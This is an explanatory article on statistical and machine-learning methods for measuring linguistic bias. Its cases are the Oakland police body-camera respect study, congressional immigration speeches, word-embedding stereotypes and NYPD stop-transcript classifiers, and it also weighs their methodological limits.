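# Detecting subtle linguistic bias in police stops, political speech and word embeddings

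## What these studies look for and how they measure it

Since about 2016, linguists, psychologists and computer scientists have used statistical programs to compare the language people use to, or about, different social groups. Much of this work analyzes transcripts of police stops, political speeches about immigration, and the very large collections of news, books and web pages from which programs compute how words relate to one another. Most of the differences are too small or too thinly spread to notice in a single sentence, so researchers test whether they appear across thousands of them.

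In April 2014, police in Oakland, California, told one driver they had stopped, "All right, my man", and asked him to "keep your hands on the steering wheel real quick". Another stop that month included a remark that began "Sorry to stop you" and gave the officer's name and department. Neither remark is rude, and some drivers may well prefer "my man". But a program that estimates how respectful human raters would find an officer's words scored the first remark at −0.51 and the second at 0.84, according to a New York Times report carried by the Las Vegas Sun. Dan Jurafsky, a linguist on the Stanford University team that built the program, told Stanford News (2017) that nobody had sworn and that these were "well-behaved officers". The team found "many small differences" that added up.

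Speeches can also liken immigrants to cargo or animals without calling them either. One speaker in Congress promised to vote for any bill "to prevent the dumping of undesirable" immigrants "into this country", and a sentence in the same archive mentions "the herding" of immigrants "into stockades". People usually dump goods and herd cattle. Card, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Computational analysis of 140 years of US political speeches*, scored such sentences by how easily a word for cargo, or for an animal, could replace the speaker's word for the immigrants.

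Bias in a newspaper's coverage may not be visible in any single sentence. *A Framework for the Computational Linguistic Analysis of Dehumanization* (Mendelsohn, Tsvetkov and Jurafsky, 2020) lists the words closest in usage to "gay" and to "homosexual" in the New York Times of 2015. Although the two terms have almost the same dictionary meaning, the words near "gay" included "couples", "marriage" and "equality", while those near "homosexual" included "adultery", "pedophilia" and "abhorrent". No single article contains either list.

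The ideas behind these studies are older than the programs they use. Politeness theory, which goes back to Erving Goffman's work on "face" in the 1960s and Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson's 1987 book, describes how speakers soften commands and other acts that threaten a listener's standing. Social psychologists have also long tried to measure prejudices that people do not state openly. Researchers gained new text to analyze in the 2010s, when archives of political speech became available in digital form and police forces adopted body-worn cameras, which record video and sound of encounters. Scientific American's *AI Analysis of Body Camera Videos* recounts that President Obama proposed $75 million for the cameras after a police officer killed the teenager Michael Brown in 2014.

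### Difference, bias and prejudice

A group-level difference, or disparity, is a difference between the average language that people use to or about two groups, whatever its cause. Linguistic bias is a disparity that remains after accounting for the legitimate reasons for it. For example, if officers speak more curtly when the offence is serious, and they stop drivers of one group for serious offences more often, the averages will differ even if every officer would handle the same stop in the same way. The case for bias is stronger if drivers from the two groups still hear different language when the offence, the kind of place and the outcome of the stop are the same. Researchers still have to argue that they have accounted for every legitimate reason, and people disagree about which reasons are legitimate.

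Neither term describes a state of mind, although psychologists often use "bias" that way. *Using word embeddings to investigate cultural biases* (Durrheim, Schuld and colleagues, 2022) starts from a definition of bias as a "subjectively based preference" for one conclusion over others. An officer can speak differently to two drivers without noticing it, and a prejudiced officer can be so courteous that the transcript shows no trace of the prejudice. The Oakland data cover 245 officers, and an average over all of them does not necessarily describe any one of them. Jennifer Eberhardt, the psychologist who worked with Jurafsky on that study, cautioned that its findings "are not proof of bias or wrongdoing" by individuals. A collection of news articles by thousands of writers has no single speaker whose intentions one could ask about.

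Researchers use the term "bias" loosely. In *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes*, Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2017) use "embedding bias" to mean a difference in distance between words, which in the stricter vocabulary is only a group-level difference.

### Collecting and labelling the text

Studies in this field use much the same method, partly because some share researchers. Jurafsky is a co-author of the police, immigration and newspaper studies above, and of Garg's. Researchers collect text, label each piece by the group it addresses or describes, turn the language into a number, compare the groups' averages, control for other factors that could explain a gap, and check the number against human judgement.

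The collections differ greatly in size. For *Language from police body camera footage shows racial disparities in officer respect*, Voigt, Camp and colleagues (2017) had professionals transcribe 183 hours of footage from 981 stops in Oakland, and kept the 36,738 usable utterances that officers directed at drivers. Card and colleagues began with 17 million speeches in Congress between 1880 and 2020 and picked out about 200,000 on immigration. One of the sets of word vectors that Garg and colleagues used came from about 100 billion words of Google News. The collections are also incomplete. The 981 Oakland stops, for example, came from a single month and were 68% of that month's 1,440 stops of black and white drivers, so the findings hold for the whole month only if the missing stops resemble the others.

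How a study labels groups can determine which questions it can answer. Studies of police stops use the driver's race, and studies of speeches use the speaker's party or a nationality the speaker mentions. Word embeddings have no speakers or listeners, so researchers pick seed words to stand for each group, such as "he" and "she" for gender and, often, surnames for ethnicity. Garg and colleagues chose 20 surnames per ethnic group from US data on surnames by ethnicity. The procedure gave almost identical lists for White and Black Americans, so they had to leave Black Americans out of the analysis.

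### Three ways to turn language into a number

One way is to have people rate a sample and then fit a formula that reproduces their ratings. Voigt and colleagues showed 414 officer utterances to 70 participants, together with whatever the driver had said just before but without the driver's race, and asked how respectful, polite, friendly, formal and impartial the officer was. A program then counted features that politeness theory picks out, such as apologies, thanks, "please", formal titles like "sir" and informal ones like "bro". Linear regression, the standard method for predicting one quantity from several others, ties the two together:

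respect score = b₀ + b₁f₁ + b₂f₂ + …

Each f is the count of one feature in the utterance (on a logarithmic scale, so that a fifth "sir" adds less than the first), and each b is a weight. The method picks the weights that bring the scores closest to the human ratings. The program can then score all 36,738 utterances. Anyone can look up what each feature contributes, which helps when the result is contentious. But anything not on the list of features, such as sarcasm, has no effect on the score.

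A classifier, which needs no word list, is a program that assigns labels to new text after training on examples that people have labelled. Card and colleagues had five annotators label 7,626 passages from congressional speeches by whether each was about immigration and, if so, whether its tone was for immigration, against it or neutral. They used these passages to train RoBERTa, a neural network that already had general training on English text. The average tone is the percentage of speeches for immigration minus the percentage against. If 50 speeches in 100 are for it, 30 against and 20 neutral, the average tone is +20.

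The classifier labeled tone correctly only about 65% of the time, but it can still be useful for measuring average tone. Most of its mistakes confused neutral passages with positive or negative ones, and mistakes that don't lean in a particular direction largely cancel out in an average over thousands of speeches. Mistakes that lean differently for different groups distort comparisons between those groups.

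The remaining method measures distances between words and needs no human labels to start. It relies on an observation linguists made in the 1950s that words with similar meanings tend to occur in similar contexts. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with the word "ongchoi". A reader who doesn't know the word, but sees it described as sautéed with garlic, served over rice and having leaves, will guess that it is a leafy green, because "spinach" and "chard" appear in similar contexts.

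A program can do the same by counting. It goes through a text and records, for each word, how often every other word appears within, say, four words on either side. In the textbook's counts from Wikipedia, "cherry" has "pie" nearby 442 times, "sugar" 25 times and "computer" twice, while "digital" has "pie" nearby 5 times, "sugar" 4 times and "computer" 1,670 times. Each row of counts is a list of numbers, a vector, and one can picture it as an arrow. The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two arrows:

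cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

u · v is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two lists, and ‖u‖ is the length of the arrow for u. The cosine is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Using the five informative columns printed in the textbook, the cosine is about 0.97 for "cherry" and "strawberry" and about 0.02 for "cherry" and "digital".

Vectors of raw counts are unwieldy, with tens of thousands of entries, most of them zero. A word embedding represents the same kind of information with a few hundred numbers per word, which a program learns by predicting missing words. Durrheim and colleagues give the example of a headline about immigration arrests with the word after "illegal" missing. The program scores candidates such as "immigrants", "refugees" and "foreigners", compares its prediction with the real word, and adjusts its numbers slightly.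 After many adjustments, words that fit the same gaps have similar vectors, even if they never appear side by side.

To measure a group-level difference, researchers compare two distances. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, point out that "nurse" being close to "woman" need not be a sign of bias, since it is also fairly close to "man" (all three words refer to people). Unequal distances suggest bias. The simplest measure is the cosine of "nurse" and "she" minus the cosine of "nurse" and "he". They also note that "male nurse" is several times more frequent in text than "female nurse", because writers tend to leave out what readers will assume, so simply counting word pairs would associate nursing with men. The vectors still put "nurse" nearer to "female" because they draw on all the contexts in which each word appears.

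A weakness of this kind of embedding is that it gives each word one vector for all its senses. When Garg and colleagues listed the occupations closest to White surnames, "smith" ranked first. They dropped it from their statistical tests because Smith is a common surname.

### Comparing the groups

Once every utterance or speech has a score, it is easy to compare averages. To control for other factors, researchers use regression again, this time to predict the score. Voigt and colleagues' main model included the driver's race, age and gender, the officer's race, whether the officer carried out a search, and whether the stop ended in a warning, a citation or an arrest. Each factor's coefficient is the difference in score associated with that factor when the others are held equal. The coefficient for a search was −0.08, meaning that officers' utterances scored 0.08 lower on average in stops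 with a search than in otherwise similar stops without one. The comparison accounts only for the factors in the model, so a factor that nobody recorded could still explain a coefficient.

The 95% confidence interval around that −0.08 ran from −0.11 to −0.05. If the researchers repeatedly drew new samples and computed an interval from each, about 95 in 100 of the intervals would contain the true value. An interval that excludes zero is therefore decent evidence that a difference exists. The result is harder to interpret when the interval includes zero. Among the 414 utterances that people rated, for example, the coefficient of the driver's race for formality was −0.01, with an interval from −0.19 to 0.16, which is consistent with no difference or a modest one in either direction. A confidence interval accounts only for sampling error, so a narrow one doesn't show that the score measures respect.

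Intervals can also be too narrow because utterances from the same stop resemble one another, as do stops by the same officer. The 36,738 utterances therefore provide less evidence than 36,738 independent ones would. Voigt and colleagues allowed for this by giving each officer and each stop a separate baseline in the model.

### Checking against human judgement

Before comparing a program with people, researchers check that the people agree with each other. Card and colleagues report Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Their annotators reached 0.76 on whether a passage was about immigration but only 0.48 on its tone, so they disagreed about tone roughly half as much as people labelling at random would have. This disagreement probably causes much of the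 classifier's trouble with tone. Voigt and colleagues report values between 0.73 and 0.91 for Cronbach's alpha, a different statistic that measures how consistent a panel's combined ratings are and tends to rise as the panel grows. The two alphas are not on the same scale, so these values don't show that respect is easier to judge than tone.

Researchers then check the program's scores against human judgments. Bolukbasi and colleagues asked ten online workers per occupation whether it was stereotypically male, stereotypically female or neutral, and compared the answers with each occupation's position between "he" and "she" in the embedding. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings match exactly and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.51, so the orderings agree broadly but with many exceptions. Researchers can't survey readers from past decades, so for old text Garg and colleagues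 used census records of who held which jobs in each decade and, for adjectives, ratings that psychologists had collected in 1977 and 1990.

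## Human ratings scaled up by a model: the Oakland traffic stops

In 2014 the City of Oakland hired Jennifer Eberhardt and her team to help its police comply with a federal order to collect and analyze data on stops by race, according to Stanford News. Oakland's officers had worn cameras since 2010, but the footage usually served only as evidence about a particular incident. Voigt and colleagues used a month of this footage to study ordinary traffic stops.

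The 981 stops involved 682 Black drivers and 299 white drivers. Stops lasted about 11 minutes on average, and the 245 officers made an average of four each. Department policy required officers to turn on the camera before they reached the driver, so the recordings should include the first words of the conversation. Transcribers worked from the video and marked who was speaking, and a program then removed whatever officers said to dispatchers or to one another. The unit of analysis is the utterance, or one turn of speech, which may be a single "Okay" or several sentences.

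### What the raters judged

Voigt and colleagues first tested whether people agree about how respectful an officer is from a short written exchange. They randomly drew exchanges in which the officer spoke at least five words and the officer and driver together spoke at least 15. This gave 414 officer utterances, 312 to Black drivers and 102 to white drivers. Seventy Stanford students each read 60 exchanges, and at least ten students read each exchange. They rated the officer from 1 to 4 on each of the five scales, which ran between opposites such as judgmental and impartial. The researchers had removed names and places and withheld the driver's race and gender.

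Raters scored utterances to Black drivers lower on all five scales. The table shows each gap in scale points and each scale's contribution to two combined measures, respect and formality. The contributions come from Voigt's talk *Computing Social Meaning*.

| Scale | Gap, Black minus white | 95% interval | Weight in respect | Weight in formality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respectful | −0.23 | −0.34 to −0.11 | 0.47 | 0.03 |
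| Polite | −0.23 | −0.35 to −0.12 | 0.49 | −0.04 |
| Friendly | −0.24 | −0.36 to −0.12 | 0.47 | −0.39 |
| Impartial | −0.26 | −0.39 to −0.12 | 0.50 | −0.11 |
| Formal | −0.16 | −0.30 to −0.03 | 0.27 | 0.91 |

The researchers used combined measures because the five scales overlap. Someone who finds an officer polite will usually find the officer friendly too, so gaps on all five scales amount to far fewer than five separate findings. Principal component analysis, a standard way of reducing overlapping measurements to a few, finds the weighted sum of the scales that captures as much of the variation between utterances as possible, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much as possible of what remains. The first sum accounted for 71.3% of the variation. It is a nearly even mix of respectful, polite, friendly and impartial, with a smaller share of formal, and the researchers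 named it Respect. The second accounted for 21.9% and is mostly the formal scale, minus some friendliness. They named it Formality.

The gap is −0.16 on the raw formal scale but essentially zero on the Formality component, once that is separated from Respect. The raw gap therefore comes from whatever the formal scale shares with the other four scales. This matters because one innocent explanation of the findings is that officers are stiff with white drivers and casual with Black ones, but equally respectful to both. On the Respect component, utterances to white drivers were 0.17 standard deviations higher, a borderline result with an interval from 0.00 to 0.33. The separate scales show clearer gaps, but 414 utterances are too few to settle much, and they cannot show how officers differ from one another or how a conversation changes as it goes on.

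### Turning politeness into counts

The researchers therefore needed a program that could rate the remaining utterances as the students would have. They based its features on politeness theory, which distinguishes two kinds of politeness. Negative politeness lessens an imposition, as when an officer apologizes for the stop, softens a request with "just" or "a little", or adds "please". Positive politeness shows that the speaker values the listener, for example by greeting them, using "sir" or "ma'am", or telling them to drive safely. A traffic stop calls for a good deal of both because the driver is not free to leave.

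The team turned each strategy into a feature that a program can count. The program finds apologies, thanks and titles mostly by looking up words in a list. It finds questions tacked on to requests ("do that for me, will you?") by searching for a pattern of words. For "just", it analyzes the grammar of the sentence, because the word softens a request only in some positions. The team also counted two signs of an anxious officer, stumbles such as "w- well" and orders to keep hands on the wheel. They report that their results hold without these two. There were 32 features in all, and the fitting procedure kept only those that noticeably improved the prediction.

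In one utterance from Voigt's talk, an officer tells a driver that "it just says" the driver has fixed something, and then adds: "No problem. Thank you very much, sir." The program finds one reassurance ("no problem"), one expression of gratitude ("thank you"), one formal title ("sir") and possibly a softening "just". The usual way to put the counts on a logarithmic scale is to take log(1 + count), which turns a count of zero into 0 and a count of one into 0.69. If the team did the same, the score is

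b₀ + 0.69 × (b for reassurance + b for gratitude + b for formal title + …)

and every feature that does not occur drops out. The article plots the individual weights as a chart. By the account in Voigt (2019), in *Computational linguistic models of police-community interaction*, apologies and reassurance have the most influence. The total for this utterance is 2.07. The scale runs in standard deviations of the student ratings, with zero at about the average, so 2.07 is very high. "There you go, ma'am. Drive safe, please." scores 1.21, and "So let me see that registration stuff, bro" scores −1.03.

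The scores do not always match what a reader might feel. "Where are you guys coming from? Don't lie." scores −0.57, so it rates as more respectful than the request for "registration stuff", though many drivers would surely mind being suspected of lying more than being called "bro". The features cover forms of address and ways of softening a request, but few would detect an accusation. They also miss some slights that can be courteous in form, such as telling drivers that they are getting off lightly ("I'm giving you a big break today"). Preliminary results in *Does This Vehicle Belong to You?*, a set of lecture slides (Jurafsky, 2018), suggest that officers were twice as likely to say this to Black drivers as to white drivers, although both groups were equally likely to get only a warning.

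### How closely the formula follows the raters

The formula's adjusted R² is 0.258, which means that the features account for about a quarter of the variation in how respectful the students found the utterances. The adjustment is a penalty for the number of features, since extra features always improve the fit a little. The rest of the variation comes from things the features miss and from noise in the ratings. According to Zhang's (2019) reading-group slides, *Language from policy body camera footage shows racial disparities in officer respect*, the team also tried three other kinds of model on the same features, and none did better. One of them, a random forest, can pick up combinations of features that a simple sum misses, so the simple formula is probably not what limits the accuracy.

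Voigt and colleagues put more weight on a comparison of errors. The root-mean-square error is

RMSE = √( (1/n) Σ (rating − prediction)² )

which is roughly the size of a typical miss. For respect it was 0.840. When the researchers treated each rater as if that person were a program predicting the other raters, the average rater's error was 0.842. On this basis they say that the model agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other.

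The formula is about as accurate as a single student, but that is a weak test. On a scale with a standard deviation of 1, giving every utterance the average score would produce an error of about 1, and the formula and the single student both improve on this by only about 16%. A single student is also easier to match than a panel. Averaging ten people's ratings largely cancels out their individual quirks, whereas the formula makes the same mistake every time a given phrase appears. If officers use that phrase more often with one group, the mistake becomes part of the measured gap.

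The figures may also overstate how well the model performs. The article describes the R² as adjusted, while Jurafsky's slides describe the same number as cross-validated, which would mean that the team tested the formula on utterances it had not used for fitting. Cross-validation is a much harder test. The raters also never saw an officer's turn shorter than five words, but the average utterance in the full collection is only about nine words long, and many must be shorter than five. The formula was not fitted to utterances that short.

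The model did worse than the average rater on formality, with an error of 0.882 against 0.764, and its adjusted R² was 0.190. This imprecision could be part of the reason the full data show no racial difference in formality.

### The gap across the whole month

The researchers' main model controlled for the people involved and the outcome of the stop. Utterances to white drivers scored higher for respect, with a coefficient of 0.05 and an interval from 0.03 to 0.08. Officers also spoke more respectfully to older drivers (0.07) and in stops that ended in a citation (0.04). The officer's race made no significant difference.

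The team tested the other explanations they had data for. Officers might be curter in dangerous neighborhoods, but for the 965 stops with a known location, neither the local crime rate nor the density of businesses predicted respect. They might also be curter about serious offences, so the researchers had Oakland officers rate the seriousness of 869 stops from 1 to 4. Seriousness did not predict respect, and the racial gap stayed much the same. Black drivers were in fact stopped for less serious offences on average, with a rating of 2.17 against 2.38 for white drivers, according to Jurafsky's slides. Searches and arrests could also make a conversation tenser, but the result was essentially the same in the 781 stops without either.

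The gap does not appear to come from a few bad officers. Ninety officers in the data stopped both Black and white drivers, and for each one the researchers subtracted the average score with Black drivers from the average score with white drivers. The differences formed a roughly bell-shaped curve, whatever the officer's race. In New York's stop-and-frisk records, by contrast, a small number of outlying officers account for a substantial part of the racial disparity. But the Oakland curve is weak evidence about individual officers. Officers averaged four stops each, so some of these differences must rest on one Black driver and one white driver, and chance alone would spread them out. The other 155 officers stopped drivers of only one race, so the comparison is impossible for them.

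Officers' respect scores also rose from the beginning to the end of a stop, by 0.45 with white drivers (interval 0.38 to 0.54) and by 0.24 with Black drivers (0.19 to 0.29), while their speech became less formal with both. The gap in respect was present in the first 5% of the stop and widened from then on. Some of the rise probably occurs because officers end stops by thanking drivers and telling them to take care. If so, white drivers got more of these courtesies. Jurafsky's examples of what officers said more often to white drivers include many such lines, for instance "All right. You have a safe night, okay?"

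The politeness features do not capture all the differences in how officers spoke to drivers of different races. In a separate test, the team trained a classifier to guess the driver's race from the officer's words, using the same features together with common words and short phrases. Zhang reports that it was right 67.7% of the time on a balanced sample, where blind guessing would be right half the time. This shows that officers' language differs by more than chance, but not that the differences are disrespectful. Some of the words that helped the classifier could reflect different reasons for the stop.

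### A small coefficient and large percentages

A coefficient of 0.05 looks negligible on a scale where 1 is a standard deviation of the ratings, but the same paper reports that white drivers were 57% more likely to hear an utterance scored in the most respectful tenth, and Black drivers were 61% more likely to hear one in the least respectful tenth. Many news readers have probably seen only the percentages.

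Both can be true, as some rough arithmetic shows. The percentages must compare shares of utterances rather than drivers' chances of hearing at least one such utterance, because with about 37 utterances in a stop, nearly every driver would hear one. Suppose white drivers heard 30% of all utterances, in line with their share of the stops. Then the 57% figure means that about 13.4% of the utterances white drivers heard were in the top tenth, against 8.5% of those Black drivers heard. For the bottom tenth, the shares are about 7.0% and 11.3%.

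Out of every hundred utterances, a white driver heard about five more from the top of the scale and four fewer from the bottom than a black driver did. If those nine utterances each score one point above or below a middling one, they move the average by only 0.09, so a large relative difference in uncommon utterances becomes a small difference in the average. The other ninety or so are much alike for both groups, and many contain no politeness feature, so the formula gives them the same score regardless of the driver's race.

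The percentages still imply a gap of 0.09, while the coefficient is 0.05. One reason may be that the percentages appear to be raw comparisons, while the coefficient adjusts for the outcome of the stop and the other factors. The way the model codes the two groups may also contribute. Respect rose during a stop by 0.45 for white drivers and 0.24 for Black drivers, a difference of 0.21, but the paper gives the coefficient for that difference as 0.10. A regression coefficient is half the gap when the two groups are coded as −1 and +1 rather than 0 and 1. If the main model used the same coding, the adjusted gap between the groups is about 0.10, which is twice the printed coefficient but still small.

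"Least respectful" is a rank within a polite set of conversations. One of the researchers says in Governing's *Body Cam Study Finds Oakland Police Speak Less Respectfully to Black People* that officers "on average spoke fairly respectfully to people". Jurafsky's slides go further and describe the result as extra respect for white drivers, with no significant disrespect towards Black drivers. Whether that is reassuring depends on how much respect one thinks drivers are owed. A driver who never hears an insult can't know how officers spoke to other drivers, and any harm would show up across many stops rather than in any one.

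### What could cause the gap

Voigt and colleagues call the disparities clear and the causes "less clear". They studied one city for one month, just before a reform. In May 2014, Oakland began training all its police employees in procedural justice, which stresses fair and respectful treatment, according to the City of Oakland's *Stanford University Releases Results of Groundbreaking Analysis of Oakland Police Body Camera* (2017). In *Leveraging body-worn camera footage to assess the effects of training*, Camp, Voigt and colleagues (2024) later used footage to measure what training does.

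Differences in how drivers behave might also explain the gap. The researchers grant that this may contribute, since tensions in Oakland and distrust of the police could make some Black drivers frightened or angry, and officers may respond in kind. But they argue that it cannot be the whole cause, because the students could see what the driver had just said and still rated officers lower with Black drivers. The gap was also already present in the first 5% of a stop, when the driver has hardly spoken.

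The second reason is the stronger one. A rater who reads a single turn of the driver's speech does not know the driver's tone or what happened three minutes earlier. This is less of a problem at the start of a stop. The first 5% of an average stop lasts about 34 seconds, and in that time the officer has little to react to except the driving, the car, and the driver's appearance and manner. Those could still affect how the officer speaks, so the test does not isolate race.

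Later work by the same group also makes it less likely that driver behavior is the main explanation. Voigt's 2019 dissertation classifies what drivers do in these conversations and finds them overwhelmingly compliant. It also finds that when Black and white drivers are less compliant in the same way, such as by rejecting fault or deflecting a question, officers respond to them differently. In Jurafsky's preliminary results, drivers whose officers were more respectful in the first half of the stop used fewer angry words and swear words in the second half. This is only a correlation, but it fits the idea that how officers speak at least partly influences how drivers speak.

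### Criticism of the method

Zhang's slides raise a problem with the controls. The main model compares stops with the same outcome, but race may affect the outcome, which is decided after the officer meets the driver. Suppose officers only warn white drivers for small infractions but cite Black drivers for the same ones. Cited Black drivers would then have committed less serious infractions, on average, than cited white drivers, so adjusting for the outcome could make the gap look smaller or larger than it is. The seriousness ratings help with this, though they come from the same police department. Leaving out stops with arrests or searches doesn't help, because that also selects stops by their outcome. Zhang still finds the raw averages compelling, and they don't adjust for the outcome.

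The raters have drawn more criticism than the statistics. Heather Mac Donald, a prominent defender of the police, stresses in City Journal's *Conjuring Disrespect* that college students did the rating and that they rated only 1.1% of the utterances. The 1.1% is a weak objection because, as in an opinion poll, the number of cases matters rather than their share of the total. But 414 utterances is a small sample for choosing among 32 features. With about 13 utterances per feature, the weight of an uncommon one, perhaps an apology, could depend on a handful of examples.

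The objection to using students as raters is fairer, since Stanford undergraduates may not hear "my man" as an Oakland driver does. Voigt's talk lists a replication with new utterances and another with people recruited through the Department of Motor Vehicles. Jurafsky reports that a large, racially diverse sample of raters found the same gap, and that the raters' own race made no difference. This is good evidence that the ratings are not peculiar to students, although both sources are slides and give no figures. The replications also concern the average rating, whereas *A Multi-Perspective Machine Learning Approach to Evaluate Police-Driver Interaction*, from a project on Los Angeles footage, rejects the idea that there is one correct rating for a model to learn and proposes keeping observers' disagreements in the model.

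Zhang adds that the raters may not have been entirely blind to race, because they read the driver's words, which could have revealed it. If a rater guessed that a driver was Black, the guess might have lowered the rating (by making a familiar tone look condescending) or raised it. This affects the student ratings directly, but it affects the full analysis only through the weights, since the program scores only the officer's words.

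In *PNAS 2017 Replication Code and Data*, Voigt, Camp and colleagues (2017) released the code and an anonymized data file for each of the three studies, so anyone can rerun the regressions, drop the controls that Zhang questions, or check how the model codes race. They did not release the transcripts for privacy reasons, so nobody outside the project can show the 36,738 utterances to different raters or count features that the team left out.

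## Later studies of police footage in New York and Los Angeles

The researchers behind the Oakland study later applied their methods in New York, where a federal court wanted to know whether officers were detaining people without documenting the stop. In 2013 the court had found that the New York City Police Department (NYPD) stopped people on the street without sufficient grounds and engaged in racial profiling. It appointed an independent monitor and ordered the department to introduce body-worn cameras. Officers recorded about 4.7 million videos of investigative encounters in 2023, far more than auditors can watch.

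Mylan Denerstein, the current monitor, has filed two studies of this footage with the court. *CUNY ISLG Study of NYPD Stop and Frisk* (Denerstein, 2025) reports an audit by retired judges, which Kathleen Doherty and Annie Chen ran at the City University of New York (CUNY). *Stanford Study of NYPD Stop and Frisk Practices* (Denerstein, 2026) presents a computational study by Rob Voigt, Nicholas Camp, Dan Sutton and Jennifer Eberhardt.

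### Four levels of encounter

New York law sorts police encounters into four levels, named after the 1976 case *People v. De Bour*. At Level 1 an officer asks for information and needs only an "objective credible reason" to approach. At Level 2 an officer with a "founded suspicion" of crime may ask accusatory questions, but the person is still free to leave. Level 3 is a stop, in which the person is not free to leave and the officer needs reasonable suspicion that this particular person has committed, is committing or is about to commit a crime. Level 4 is an arrest or summons and requires probable cause.

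Officers must file a report on every stop, and supervisors review the reports. If an officer detains someone but labels the video Level 2, there is no report to review. An encounter is legally a stop if a reasonable person would not have felt free to leave, which depends partly on what the officer said.

For the CUNY audit, twelve retired judges reviewed footage from two months in spring 2022, and at least two had to agree on each finding. Among 622 encounters that officers had recorded as low-level (Level 1 or 2), the judges found unreported stops in 19, or about 3%. Officers recorded roughly 200,000 low-level encounters in those two months, so the same rate would imply about 6,000 unreported stops, compared with 3,398 encounters that officers recorded as stops. This projection is crude because only 62% of the low-level encounters that the researchers sampled were complete and within the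 study's scope, and the rate in the rest is unknown. Even in encounters that officers had recorded as stops, 23% of the people stopped had no report.

### Predicting the level from a transcript

The Stanford team tested whether a program could recognize a stop from its transcript, using 1,702 of the CUNY encounters and 1,156 recordings that officers had labelled Level 2 and the monitor's team had audited between 2022 and 2024. Transcription software from Axon, the company that hosts the footage, made about 31 errors per 100 words and often misidentified the speaker. The researchers describe their subject as officers' language, but the models use every word in the transcript, including what civilians said.

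The best model is simple. It counts words and phrases of up to three words, keeps the 5,000 most common, and gives less weight to those that appear in nearly every transcript. A linear support vector machine then learns a weight for each phrase and adds up the weights, much as the Oakland formula does, except that the program finds the useful phrases itself. Calibration then converts the sum into a probability. If the calibration is good, about 60 of every 100 recordings given a probability of 60% are stops.

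The researchers trained the model on four-fifths of the recordings and tested it on the remaining fifth, repeating this five times. They used equal numbers of stops and low-level encounters, so guessing would be right half the time. The table also shows how many percentage points higher the model's estimated probability of a stop was for low-level encounters with Hispanic or Black civilians than for those with white and other civilians, after controlling for factors such as gender, borough and local crime.

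| Task | Footage | Accuracy | Hispanic gap | Black gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly recorded stops vs. low-level encounters | CUNY | 91.0% | +7.5 | +7.4 |
| Unreported stops vs. genuine low-level encounters | Monitor's audits | 72.9% | +5.5 | +8.9 |
| All stops vs. all low-level encounters | Both | 81.7% | +9.0 | +10.3 |

Two neural networks trained on general English did no better than this model. The 91% figure shows that ordinary stops and ordinary conversations sound different. Finding hidden stops is harder, and the relevant figure for that task is 72.9%.

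Some of the 81.7% accuracy on the combined data could come from the model recognizing which collection a recording came from, for instance by its period or the kind of incident. About three-quarters of the CUNY encounters are stops, while about four-fifths of the monitor's recordings are not, so someone who knew only the collection could classify more than three-quarters of the recordings correctly. The accuracies within a single collection do not have this problem.

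### What "stop-like" means

Human reviewers who had watched the video classed the encounters behind these gaps as low-level. The gaps therefore show that low-level encounters with Black and Hispanic civilians contained more of the vocabulary of stops, not that more of them were really stops. For example, if the model gave low-level encounters with white civilians an average probability of 20% of being stops, it would give similar encounters with Black civilians about 27% to 30%. Stops of Black civilians also scored higher than stops of other people in most comparisons, while stops of Hispanic civilians did not differ significantly.

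The researchers argue that the gap raises doubts about whether a reasonable person in these encounters would feel free to leave. But the gap could also come from the makeup of the data, in which about 57% of encounters with Black civilians were stops, against 30% of those with white and other civilians. A model could learn that words common in Black speech go with stops, and then find "stop-like" language wherever Black people speak. To test this, the team trained a model only on encounters with Black civilians, so that it could not use differences between Black and white speech. The gap in low-level encounters was still 6.8 points for Black civilians and 6.9 for Hispanic civilians. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the objection, but it does not rule out subtler versions, since Black New Yorkers do not all speak alike, and those whom police stop most often may speak differently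 from the rest.

The way the team coded race may also contribute to the gap. An encounter in the CUNY sample counts as Black if anyone in it was Black, and as white or other only if nobody was Black or Hispanic. Encounters with several people are therefore more likely to count as Black, and they may also involve more commands, but the analysis does not control for the number of people. This coding cannot explain the gap in the monitor's recordings, because reviewers there noted the race of one main person.

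The phrases that raise the probability include "put your hands", "come over here", "hold on" and "we stopped you". For unreported stops they also include "yo", "what the fuck" and "nothing on me", though the researchers think civilians probably said the last two. *What Can AI Tell Us About NYPD Street Stops?* (Voigt, Camp and colleagues, 2026), a web summary of the study, attributes the racial gap partly to more "direct commands, casual language, and profanity" with Black and Hispanic civilians. The full report supports this only for commands, and only in consent searches, where it finds 0.28 more commands per 100 words with Black civilians and 0.21 more with Hispanic civilians. It does not compare profanity or casual language by race. The transcripts often confuse speakers, so some of the gap may come from civilians who swear or protest more because they expect trouble, rather than from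 how officers talk.

The largest racial gaps concern lawfulness. The team trained another model, 71.6% accurate, to predict whether the judges would find something unconstitutional in a stop. For stops that officers had reported, its estimates did not differ significantly by race after controls. For unreported stops, the estimated probability of a violation was 22 points higher for Black civilians and 17 points higher for Hispanic civilians. These gaps were about 15 and 12 points with a model trained only on Black civilians' encounters.

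These are predictions, and the judges' rulings do little to confirm them. The CUNY audit found that 71% of unreported stops and 72% of reported ones were constitutional. The judges did not agree on a single violation among the 20 people whom officers had stopped during supposedly low-level encounters. Doherty and Chen compared lawfulness by race, but after weighting, their comparison group amounted to only about 50 people who were neither Black nor Hispanic, and they call the result inconclusive. The computational study has the same shortage of white civilians, and scoring each stop with a model cannot make up for it.

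### Asking for consent to search

Officers may search someone without a warrant if the person freely agrees. The NYPD's Patrol Guide suggests that officers say "I can only search you, if you consent", check that the person understands, and then ask to search, but it does not require this exact wording. The Stanford team looked for this wording in every available recording of 1,770 stops from 2023 in which officers had documented asking for consent.

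The word "search" came up in 46.0% of these stops, "consent" in 12.7%, and the phrase "you understand" in 20.8%. All three came up in only 3.2%. These counts include words spoken by anyone, for any reason. The researchers read 50 transcripts containing "consent", and in only 24 did the first use come from an officer asking for or confirming permission. The same was true in only 10 of 50 transcripts containing "search", because officers were often talking to one another or about a search they had already done.

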